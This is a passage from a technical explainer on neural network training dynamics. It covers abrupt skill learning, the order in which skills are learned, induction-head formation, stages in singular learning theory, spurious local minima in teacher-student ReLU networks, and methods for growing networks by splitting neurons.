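The difficult part of the proof is dealing with possible interference between the terms. Several directions may attract the same neuron, and all neurons respond to one shared error. Ren and colleagues show that the neurons barely affect each other while their weights are tiny. Once a neuron has fitted a term, that term disappears from the error and stops attracting the other neurons.

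The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions, and many more dimensions than terms. It also requires a σ with no low-degree component, which guarantees that each term has a long plateau even when the network learns it alone. The theorem establishes how abrupt drops combine into a power law under these conditions, but not whether language consists of such terms.

The choice of optimiser can change the timing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, used Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD, to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the other. They call this the Domino effect.

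They explain it with a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The skill with the larger gradient determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. In their simplified equation, the unlearned part uᵢ of each skill shrinks at a rate proportional to that skill's share of the total gradient, pᵢuᵢ/(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂). If one skill is 100 times as frequent as the other, the rarer one is only 4.5 per cent learned when the frequent one is 99 per cent learned. Measured from the start of training, the rarer skill reaches 99 per cent in less than twice the time the frequent one took. A skill can therefore start improving abruptly because another has stopped dominating the updates, even if it would have improved steadily on its own.

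### Splitting the loss by direction

Polygenic examples are a problem for anyone looking for jumps, since several skills affect the loss on one token. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed a method called POLCA to separate these effects. It compares copies of a network saved at short intervals during training. For each example and each of a set of directions in parameter space, it estimates the change in loss due to movement in that direction as

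(slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction),

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the slopes in two directions are −3 and 2, and the parameters move by 0.1 in each. Movement in one direction lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement in the other raises it by 0.2, but an ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.1. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for every example and direction. POLCA then groups examples whose curves in a given direction have similar shapes.

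It uses the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive points in training. Some of these mainly capture oscillations in the parameters, so it discards any direction in which the average loss rose.

They first tried the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by their position in the answer but did not isolate those that depend on carrying a 1, which made up at most 51 per cent of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97 per cent of the best group. In 36 per cent of the POLCA groups, the breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss had a breakthrough that late.

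In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and a third contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. In one direction, the loss on one of these last two groups rose as the loss on the other fell.

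The carrying result is good evidence that POLCA finds real skills, because the method was given no information about carrying, but it is weaker evidence that the network learned them abruptly. POLCA forms groups separately for each direction, so it has more chances to find a very pure one. It also excludes examples whose loss rose in that direction, on average almost half of them in the addition task. A bend in the path through parameter space can also look like a breakthrough. If the parameters move at a steady speed, first in one direction and then in another, the total loss can fall steadily while the curve for the second direction stays flat and then drops.

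### The order in which skills appear

If networks work through a common list of skills, different models should learn them in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 91 small tasks, including copying, translating a word and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Of these, 38 chained simpler tasks, such as adding "-ing" and then changing the result to capitals. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers recorded the first saved copy that reached a fixed accuracy on each task.

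The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that need outside knowledge, such as translation. The agreement was much weaker when a task counted as learned once a model reached a fraction of its own best score. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which can raise the correlation between models that fail at the same tasks.

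In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. Minniti and colleagues offer a possible reason for the exceptions. In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency in the training data. When combined tasks were only 1.1 times as common as their parts in the parity data, the network learned the parts first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently without using the parts.

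A stable order of learning fits the quantisation model, but gradual learning would also produce one. If a task chains two steps with independent errors, each step must be right 89 per cent of the time before the whole chain is right 80 per cent of the time. The model therefore reaches 80 per cent on the chained task last, even if it improves gradually at each step. Liu and colleagues set out to measure order rather than abruptness, and about 20 saved copies per model would be too few to show how abrupt each change was.

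### Induction heads

The best-known jump during language-model training is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and reaches "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" a more likely next word. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position information about the token before it. The induction head then searches for a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. Because the two heads have to work together, improving either one alone helps little, as in the two-factor model.

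Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the use of earlier text to better predict later text. Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 how these heads form suddenly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the process in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters.

| Training steps | Main changes |
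|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

The heads that later made up the circuit started passing information to each other during the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The circuit then formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000, a period that covers 62 per cent of the training up to step 17,000. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the same period would fill only a tenth of the width.

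### Stages in singular learning theory

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between these stages without looking at the heads. They used the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. The coefficient depends on how quickly the set of good parameter settings around a minimum shrinks as the definition of "good" gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

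V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

For one parameter with loss w², the good settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. For loss w⁴, λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the good interval 100-fold for w², but only tenfold for w⁴. A low λ means the parameters can vary a lot without affecting the loss much. λ also distinguishes w⁴ from a perfectly flat direction, which the Hessian cannot do because both have zero curvature at the minimum.

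The theory predicts sudden switches for an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain n examples. This learner concentrates on the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss there. Take a simple solution with L = 0.51 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one with L = 0.50 and λ = 30. With 10,000 examples the totals are 5,192 and 5,276, which favours the simple solution. With 30,000 they are 15,403 and 15,309, which favours the accurate one. Both totals change smoothly, but the preferred solution switches at about 19,800 examples.

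Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. They estimated λ for saved copies of the network by sampling parameter settings close to each copy and measuring how far the loss rose. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off. Most of the stages matched changes in the network's behaviour or internal structure, and other random seeds gave similar stages. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum, which a network has not reached in the middle of training, but the estimates were stable.

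This method needs no prior knowledge of the mechanism, unlike the progress measures for modular addition. Researchers still have to work out what changed, and they found nothing significant in the fifth and last stage. The estimate also fell while the previous-token heads were forming, which suggests that the network became simpler. Standard accounts of learning in stages, including the saddle-to-saddle theory, predict growing complexity, so they do not explain this drop.

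A second experiment used a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. After step 40,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A test loss computed on typical inputs would not have shown the decline.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum essay, argues that none of this explains why networks generalise. A function with a low coefficient λ need not be simple, it argues, because the coefficient depends on how the parameters produce the function. In the one-parameter model f(x) = (2w − w²)x⁴, for example, if the right answer is x⁴, the loss near w = 1 is proportional to (w − 1)⁴, so λ is ¼. If the right answer is zero everywhere, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w², so λ is ½. The simpler function therefore has the higher coefficient. One reply is that λ was only ever meant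 to measure complexity relative to a particular model. The essay accepts that the theory may help to explain sudden changes during training.

### Diffuse learning or very many small steps

A sceptic in the forum discussion of Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024) disputed how much can be learned from the stages in the small transformer. The sceptic argued that the stages are only roughly discrete and that a simpler explanation is enough: some abilities need several components, so they improve along an S-curve once the other components are in place. The sceptic expected the behaviours that matter most to be spread over a large fraction of the parameters, so their development would either not resemble a phase transition at all or consist of a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes. A defender of the theory expected most transitions to take relatively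 few training steps, and suggested measuring the coefficient for parts of the network or the data.

This disagreement combines the question of how quickly a network changes with the question of where it changes. A change could be abrupt and still involve most of the parameters, or gradual and confined to a few attention heads. Deleting components can show where an ability is located, as it did for modular addition, but not how quickly it formed.

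Repeated training runs could settle the question about time. Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each model size, noted that some of their sharp drops might be noise, and proposed training with many random seeds at each size. The individual runs would need to be compared with each other, because their average could be smooth even if each run jumped at a different time.

Suppose learning a skill lowers the loss on certain examples from 4 to 0, and the average over runs has reached 2. If the loss drops in one jump, about half the runs will be near 4 and half near 0, so the standard deviation will be 2. If every run improves gradually at the same pace, all of them will be near 2. If the loss drops in K equal steps whose timing varies independently between runs, the standard deviation will be 2/√K, or 0.2 for 100 steps. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which runs split into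 good and poor performers, a pattern closer to a single jump.

A second check is to split the examples into narrower groups. The drops should be shorter in these groups if the skill is made of small steps, but equally broad if learning is gradual. With 10,000 steps, though, the standard deviation between runs would be only 0.02, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The theories of tiny transitions and gradual learning would then make nearly the same predictions about anything measurable from the loss.

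## Local minima that trap small networks

The plateaus described so far were temporary, because moving the weights in some direction still lowered the loss. A network can also get stuck permanently at a spurious local minimum, even though other weights would give a lower loss. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether this happens in ordinary networks.

### From linear networks to random landscapes

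The networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s were small, and training them often failed. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that multilayer networks came to seem finicky and unreliable, which helped push researchers towards methods whose loss has a single valley. Others concluded from simulations that local minima were either rare or good enough in practice. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, pointed out that no mathematical result supported this optimism, and supplied such a result for linear networks with one hidden layer.

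Such a network can only approximate the best linear fit to its data. If the hidden layer has p neurons, the network can keep at most p independent components of that fit. Baldi and Hornik proved that at each point of zero gradient, the network keeps some set of p components or fewer. With ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden neurons, there are 120 possible sets of three components. The network is at the global minimum when it keeps the three strongest. The other 119 sets are saddles, because the network can gradually exchange a weaker component for a stronger one and lower its loss all the way. Solutions that keep fewer than three components are saddles too. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth and width have no spurious minima under squared loss.

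Researchers found it harder to establish whether nonlinear networks have local minima, even for XOR, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) review the earlier work in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*. One paper claimed that the XOR landscape had no local minima, and a year later another group found that the suspected minima were saddle points. A more recent study did find local minima, and more of them as the hidden layer grew. In their own measurements on several classification problems, Bosman and colleagues found fewer local minima as the number of dimensions increased.

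A more general argument comes from the statistics of random functions. At a point of zero gradient in N dimensions, the surface may curve up or down along each of N principal directions. If it curves up along all of them, the point is a local minimum. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 for N = 10 and about 1 in 10³⁰ for N = 100. The curvatures of a random function are not independent, but physicists reached a similar conclusion for a broad class of random Gaussian functions. They also found that points of zero gradient with higher loss have a larger share of directions that lead down. Local minima should therefore lie almost as low as the global one.

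In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that this picture applies to neural networks, and that saddle points rather than local minima slow training. Their argument assumes that a network's loss behaves like a randomly drawn function, although the data and the architecture determine it. They tested this by locating points of zero gradient in the loss of a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. As the theory predicts, the share of directions that curve downward at these points rose with the loss, but the distribution of curvatures did not quite match the prediction.

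Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the random landscape from the network itself. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along it, provided that every neuron on the path is on. They showed that the loss then has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, under these assumptions:

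- Each path carries its own independent random input. With 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons there are a million paths, so a million independent inputs replace the real 100.
- Every path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. A real ReLU network is nonlinear precisely because the input decides which paths are on.
- A smaller set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the network, can stand in for all of them.
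- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

In a large spin glass, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band shrinks exponentially with size. Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions linking neural networks to spin glasses "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues call them "very strong" in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), and remove the restriction to ReLU. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin glasses as a simplified setting for studying gradient descent and no longer tries to derive an exact link to neural networks.

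The experiments by Choromanska and colleagues do not depend on these assumptions. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The rescaled test losses were close together for the wide networks and varied much more for the narrow ones. They concluded that poor local minima are a major problem for small networks and matter less as networks grow.

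### A student that should be able to succeed

To show that a local minimum is spurious, we have to know that a better solution exists. The teacher-student setup guarantees this. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the correct answers, and a second network of the same design, the student, learns to reproduce them. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, it can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights.

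Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied students of the form

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

The teacher has k neurons with weight vectors v₁ to v_k, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The inputs are Gaussian. The loss is half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, averaged over all possible inputs. This average has an exact formula, so the student trains on the population loss rather than on a finite set of examples it could memorise. If it gets stuck, it has failed to generalise, and more data would not help.

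Researchers had hoped to prove that this favourable setting contains no traps. They already knew that, with a finite dataset, it is easy to construct problems in which even one neuron has many spurious minima. Safran and Shamir showed that traps exist in this setting too. They ran gradient descent from random starts until the gradient almost vanished, then kept the runs whose loss was clearly above zero. At each endpoint, they verified by computer, allowing for rounding errors, that the surface curved up in every direction. They also bounded how fast the curvature could change nearby. Together these facts prove that a true local minimum lies within a tiny distance of the endpoint.

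The proof covers student and teacher networks of equal width, from 6 to 20 neurons, and several cases in which the student has one extra neuron. The traps remain if the input has more dimensions, and in high dimensions they occur for nearly all randomly chosen teachers. Of the 1,000 runs at each size, 0.3 per cent ended in a verified trap at 6 neurons, 34.6 per cent at 10, 80.3 per cent at 15 and 94 per cent at 20.

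At these sizes, making both networks larger makes the problem worse. This doesn't contradict the experiments with handwritten digits, where the network grew while the task stayed the same.

### How the neurons hold each other in place

All three trapped runs with six neurons reached essentially the same solution. Five student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons, with weights of about 0.99 in the right direction. The sixth should point along the remaining direction, v₁, but its weight there is −0.60, so it is called anti-aligned. The other five each have a weight of 0.31 along v₁, which compensates for the sixth.

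An anti-aligned neuron gets only a weak signal from the teacher's neuron, because a ReLU neuron receives gradient only from inputs that turn it on, and the teacher's neuron is off on most of those. In the exact formula, a teacher neuron at an angle θ (in radians) pulls a student neuron towards itself with strength (π − θ)/2π. This is ½ when the two point the same way, ¼ at right angles and zero when they are opposite. A student neuron training alone could still turn round, because the pull vanishes only at exactly 180 degrees.

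In the six-neuron trap, the angle is about 140 degrees and the pull is 0.11. The gradient also tends to shorten the anti-aligned neuron, which moves its weight along v₁ from −0.60 towards zero with strength 0.27. But the other five neurons already produce output in the direction v₁, and a student neuron is pushed away from directions that other students cover. Their combined push along v₁ is 0.38 in the opposite direction, which cancels the other two effects.

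The compensation works rather well. Each neuron is on for half of all inputs, so the student's average slope along v₁ is

½ × (−0.602 + 5 × 0.308) = 0.47,

compared with 0.5 for the teacher. What the student gets wrong is the side on which it responds. Take an input that lies exactly along v₁ at a distance of 1. The teacher outputs 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side, while the student outputs 1.54 and 0.60.

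The loss at this local minimum is 0.025. Moving only the anti-aligned neuron to its correct position would raise the loss to 0.38, because six neurons would then cover v₁. Moving only the other five would raise it to 0.39. The loss reaches zero only if all six move, and every path to that point first increases the loss.

The student gets stuck after learning most of the task. A student that always gave the teacher's average output would have a loss of 1.02, and the trapped network's loss is about 2.5 per cent of that. For 17 neurons, the equivalent figure is about 1 per cent, based on the average loss that Safran and Shamir report.

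### Discrete levels of loss

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) explain why trapped runs finish at only a few different losses. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Huang and colleagues therefore track these lengths and angles, expressed as overlaps, instead of the individual weights. The resulting equations hold for any number of input dimensions.

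They then sort the minima by the number of anti-aligned neurons. They assume that within a minimum, the anti-aligned neurons all behave like one another, and so do the aligned ones. For students and teachers of equal width, this leaves 11 equations, and solving them gives the loss for each number of anti-aligned neurons. The loss doesn't depend on which teacher neurons the student has missed. For example, a student of a 17-neuron teacher can miss two neurons in 136 ways, all with the same loss. In simulations from 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered at the predicted values.

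As more neurons become anti-aligned, the rest have to compensate for more. Eventually the arrangement becomes unstable, which limits how many families of minima there can be.

The exact levels depend on the teacher's neurons being at right angles. When Huang and colleagues used random teachers with 784, 392 or 196 inputs, the levels blurred progressively, but the final losses still clustered around the same values. Small random differences at the start can therefore lead to clearly separate outcomes. This could be one reason why, in some language-model experiments, training runs that differed only in their random seed split into good and poor performers, although nobody has shown that those models were in traps of this kind.

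Two changes to the training method make little difference when the network's width stays the same. SGD on fresh examples follows the same path as gradient flow when the learning rate is small enough and the input has many dimensions, so its noise does not help the student network escape local minima. With 17 neurons, the success rate was 13.24 per cent when the output weights were trained as well, and 13.25 per cent when only the first layer was trained.

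The activation function matters more. Anti-aligned neurons also appeared with leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a slight slope. They did not appear with erf, a smooth S-shaped function, although the erf networks had other local minima. The erf test used only a few starts and a variant of gradient descent that keeps each neuron's length fixed, so it is weak evidence about smooth activations in general.

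### One or two extra neurons

Huang and colleagues trained student networks with 17, 18 and 19 neurons to match a 17-neuron teacher, each from 10,000 random starts. Their table gives these shares of outcomes by number of anti-aligned neurons. The last row is 100 per cent minus the other rows.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17-neuron student | 18-neuron student | 19-neuron student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
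| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

One extra neuron eliminates the simplest trap. The equations then have no stable solution with a single anti-aligned neuron, and no run ended in one. Huang and colleagues also took a trap from the 17-neuron landscape, added a neuron, disturbed all the weights slightly and resumed training. The network returned to the trap without the extra neuron but moved away with it, because the added neuron turns the old minimum into a saddle.

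The 18-neuron student can still have traps with two or more anti-aligned neurons. The extra neuron takes part in the compensation, so these traps exist only in the wider network and are not old minima with an idle neuron attached. Studying what happens to the old traps would therefore not reveal them. Nearly a fifth of the 18-neuron runs fall outside the listed rows. Huang and colleagues also show minima with five and six anti-aligned neurons at that size, which probably account for many of these runs.

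The success rates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, which also used 10,000 starts, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13.25, 64.18 and 77.50 per cent of runs. The figure for 17 neurons matches the table above, but for 19 neurons the table gives 99.63 per cent and the comparison gives 77.50. Safran and Shamir's results support the higher figure, since they found no traps in any network with two or more extra neurons, up to a student width of 20. With one extra neuron, however, only 20.9 per cent of their runs ended in a trap, about half the share of failures in the table. Extra neurons helped a great deal in all these experiments, but the size of the benefit depended on details of the setup.

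Two spare neurons do not always prevent trapping either, and students of larger teachers may need more. Safran and Shamir found that, with one extra neuron, the share of trapped runs rose from 0.1 per cent for a 10-neuron teacher to 49.1 per cent for a 19-neuron teacher. Huang and colleagues trained students with 20, 21 and 22 neurons against a 20-neuron teacher. Some runs got trapped at high losses at all three widths, although more of the wider students escaped.

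### Adding a skip connection

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues showed in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026) that changing a network's architecture can remove local minima that extra neurons cannot. They added a linear skip connection, a set of trainable weights that runs directly from the input to the output.

The reason this could help is that

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

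Each hidden neuron contributes a V-shaped part and a linear part. In a plain network, the same weights must fit both. With Gaussian inputs the two errors do not interact, so the plain network's loss is the error in the V-shaped part plus a penalty for any mismatch in the linear part. A skip connection can correct the linear part by itself, so the neurons need to fit only the V-shaped part.

A V-shape is the same in both directions, so a neuron that points the wrong way is no longer a problem. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, an exactly reversed neuron plus a suitable skip connection gives the right answer. In the six-neuron trap, the other neurons had to lean towards v₁ to supply the missing slope, which a skip connection could have supplied instead.

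The theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues applies when the teacher has positive output weights, the weight vectors of the teacher's neurons all lie in one plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Every local minimum of the student with non-negative output weights then has zero loss. They found the proof with AI help, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

They also constructed a teacher whose students, without a skip connection, have a spurious minimum at every width from three neurons upwards. The teacher has three neurons, pointing at 0, 150 and 240 degrees in a plane. At the spurious minimum for a three-neuron student, one of the student's neurons can be split into several that point in the same direction and share its output, and the wider network is still at a local minimum. The theorem does not establish how often training would end there, so wide students might almost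 always avoid it.

The positive result does not yet cover the traps that Huang and colleagues studied, because 17 vectors at right angles to each other cannot lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but their proof relies on the order of directions around a circle, and they know of no equivalent argument in higher dimensions. The result also does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a minimum in a reasonable time, because it concerns only the landscape. For finite datasets, it excludes only false minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance, and only if the data resemble the Gaussian distribution closely enough.

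### From two-layer networks to large models

These results prove that an ordinary network can get stuck permanently, even with unlimited data and enough neurons to represent the answer. They do not show how often this happens in large models, which have many layers, take non-Gaussian inputs and usually train on a different loss. The calculations depend on a formula for the average product of two ReLU neurons' outputs, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that this formula has no counterpart for deeper networks.

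The skip connections in most large models also differ from the kind in the theorem, which is a trainable path from the input straight to the output. They carry the signal unchanged around one block of layers to the next. Practical experience suggests that skip connections make deep networks easier to train, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

Width is the most important difference and the hardest to compare. In the teacher-student setup, researchers know exactly how many neurons the task requires, and traps are most common when the student has barely enough. Nobody knows the equivalent number for predicting text. Engineers often call a model overparameterised because it has more parameters than training examples, but that doesn't mean it has more neurons than the task needs. There are proofs that very wide two-layer networks reach the global minimum, but as Huang and colleagues point out,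 they apply in the limit of infinite width and don't establish what finite width is sufficient.

Spare width probably makes complete failures rare in large models, since one or two extra neurons made such a difference in small ones. But if one part of a large model had barely enough neurons for a particular skill, that part might still get stuck while the rest kept learning. This is speculation, but such a failure would be hard to detect from the average loss, since even the 17-neuron student, with nothing else to learn, typically came within about 1 per cent of a perfect fit before it got stuck.

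It would also be hard to tell such a trap from a slow saddle, as it was even in the small networks. When Huang and colleagues kept the length of each neuron fixed, many of their 19-neuron students ended up in mixed states that are unstable according to the theory, and the runs had not settled after 12 million steps. Checking the curvature is practical for a few hundred parameters but much harder for billions. A more practical test is to train several copies from different random seeds and see whether their losses on a particular skill fall into separate groups, as they did for the 17-neuron students.

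## How a fixed architecture limits progress, and what adding neurons does

The trapped students in the teacher-student experiments had enough neurons to match their teachers exactly, so better parameters existed. A network can also stop improving because no other parameters would do better. Adding neurons can help in both cases, but for different reasons.

### Changes in parameters and changes in outputs

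Training adjusts a network's parameters, but the loss depends only on its outputs. For each training example, we can calculate the change in output that would lower the loss fastest. With the squared error (f(x) − y)², this change is 2(y − f(x)). The list of these changes, one per example, is the functional gradient with its sign reversed. They are calculated as if training could change each output independently.

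A small parameter step usually can't change a network's outputs in exactly the desired way, because each parameter affects the outputs for many examples. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, a small step δθ changes the outputs by approximately Jδθ. The tangent space is the set of all changes of this form. In *Growing Tiny Networks*, Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2024) define the expressivity bottleneck as the distance between the desired change and the closest change in the tangent space.

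In one example, the model is the line ax + b, the target is x + 2 sin x, and the inputs are 0, π/2, π and 3π/2. At a = 1 and b = 0, the desired changes in the outputs are 0, 4, 0 and −4. A small step in a and b can only produce changes that lie on a straight line when plotted against x. The closest such changes are 2.4, 0.8, −0.8 and −2.4, which cover 40 per cent of the desired change, measured by the sum of squares. The loss can still fall, but only if at least one correct output becomes wrong.

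### A model with no way down

The bottleneck can also block the desired change completely. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx and the target is |x|, with training inputs −1 and 1. The average squared error is w² + 1, which has its minimum of 1 at w = 0. Both outputs are then 0 and should rise to 1, but any change to w raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

Adding the term v·ReLU(x), with v starting at zero, leaves the initial outputs unchanged. Changing v then moves the output at x = 1 but not at x = −1. Together, w and v can produce any pair of changes to the two outputs, so the bottleneck is gone. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step of gradient descent raises v to 0.5 and cuts the loss from 1 to 0.625. After that, w starts to fall, and training converges to w = −1 and v = 2. The result equals |x| for every x, including inputs not used in training.

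The new term works because it can change the outputs in a direction that the model couldn't. A second linear term, ux, would only change them by −δ and δ, as the first one does. A neuron v·ReLU(ux) with both weights at zero wouldn't help at first either, because it would start at the saddle of the two-factor model. Verbockhaven and colleagues point out that at least one of the two weights has to be nonzero at the start.

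A large bottleneck doesn't prove that the architecture is too small. Wherever the gradient is zero, gradient descent can't make any of the desired change. This happens to wx at w = 0, where no other setting does better, but also to the trapped six-neuron student, which has a perfect solution elsewhere, and to the product ab at a = b = 0, where a small change to the parameters is enough to restart learning. Restarting from another random seed can't help the first model but could help the other two.

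### Splitting a neuron

The simplest way to add a neuron without changing the network's output is to copy an existing neuron, including its incoming weights, and divide its outgoing weight between the two copies, as in the saddle-to-saddle theory. If the original outgoing weight is v, the copies get λv and (1 − λ)v. Varying λ traces a line of parameter settings that all give the same output. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that if the gradient was zero before the split, it is zero all along this line.

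To find out whether the larger network is still stuck, move the copies apart. Shift the incoming weights of one by (1 − λ)δ and those of the other by −λδ. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀAδ,

where A is the sum over training examples of (slope of the loss with respect to the output) × vσ″(w·x) × xxᵀ, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. If some δ makes this expression negative, the point is a saddle and the larger network can escape. Fukumizu and Amari's theorem covers networks with one output and a hidden layer of smooth neurons. If the smaller network was at a minimum that curves upward in every direction, the outcomes are as follows.

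| Eigenvalues of A | Both copies keep the sign of v (λ between 0 and 1) | One copy has the opposite sign (λ below 0 or above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minimum | Saddle |
| All negative | Saddle | Local minimum |
| Some of each | Saddle | Saddle |

The same function can therefore correspond to a local minimum or a saddle, depending on how the copies divide the outgoing weight. In one simulation, Fukumizu and Amari generated data from 2σ(x) − σ(4x), a function two neurons can represent, and added slight noise. They trained a single neuron on these data, then split it into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. A was positive, and all of a million randomly chosen nearby settings had a higher error, so the two-neuron network was at a local minimum. Giving one copy 150 per cent of the outgoing weight and the other −50 per cent would have made the point a saddle.

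These mixed lines can also produce a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. In another simulation, Fukumizu and Amari started a three-neuron network close to a local minimum of this kind and updated it after every example. The training error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply. They attribute this to noise in the updates, which moves the network at random along the flat line of minima until it reaches the line's saddle points.

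*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* extends the classification to any number of copies. If the smaller network was at a saddle, every way of splitting a neuron gives another saddle. Splitting a dead neuron, whose output doesn't respond to small changes in its incoming weights, gives only local minima, so it doesn't help training escape. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) applies the construction to deep networks.

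The formula doesn't apply to ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. But adding a neuron also freed the trapped 17-neuron ReLU student.

The continuity argument also applies to model size when a single model grows by splitting neurons. Its outputs don't change at the moment of a split, so its loss changes continuously as it grows.

### Deciding what to add and when

Growth algorithms are older than this theory. Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced cascade-correlation in 1990. It trains a network until the error stops falling, then trains several candidate neurons to correlate with the remaining error, installs the best one and freezes its incoming weights. *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (Liu, Wu and Wang, 2019) criticises freezing in a related family of methods because it prevents later training from correcting earlier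 mistakes.

Their own method, splitting steepest descent, also waits until parameter updates stop lowering the loss. It then calculates a matrix like A for every neuron and selects the neurons with the most negative eigenvalues. It splits each one into two equal copies and moves them a distance ε in opposite directions along the corresponding eigenvector. This lowers the loss by about ε²/2 times the size of the eigenvalue. Waiting makes sense because ordinary gradient steps lower the loss in proportion to ε, which is much larger than ε² when ε is small.

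If all the eigenvalues are positive, no small split into positively weighted copies can reduce the loss, however many copies there are, and gradient descent pushes the copies back together. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) deals with this case by allowing copies with negative weights, which would create a saddle, as the table above shows.

Splitting keeps new neurons close to old ones. *Firefly Neural Architecture Descent* (Wu, Stone and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that can also add entirely new neurons and layers. The method temporarily adds more candidates than it will keep, each with a tiny effect on the output, and trains them for a few steps. It then keeps those that lower the loss most, within a size limit.

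*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) is designed to speed up learning after a network grows. It sets each new neuron's incoming weights to zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged. It then chooses the outgoing weights, within a fixed total size, to make the gradient on the incoming weights as large as possible. These outgoing weights can be computed directly with a singular value decomposition.

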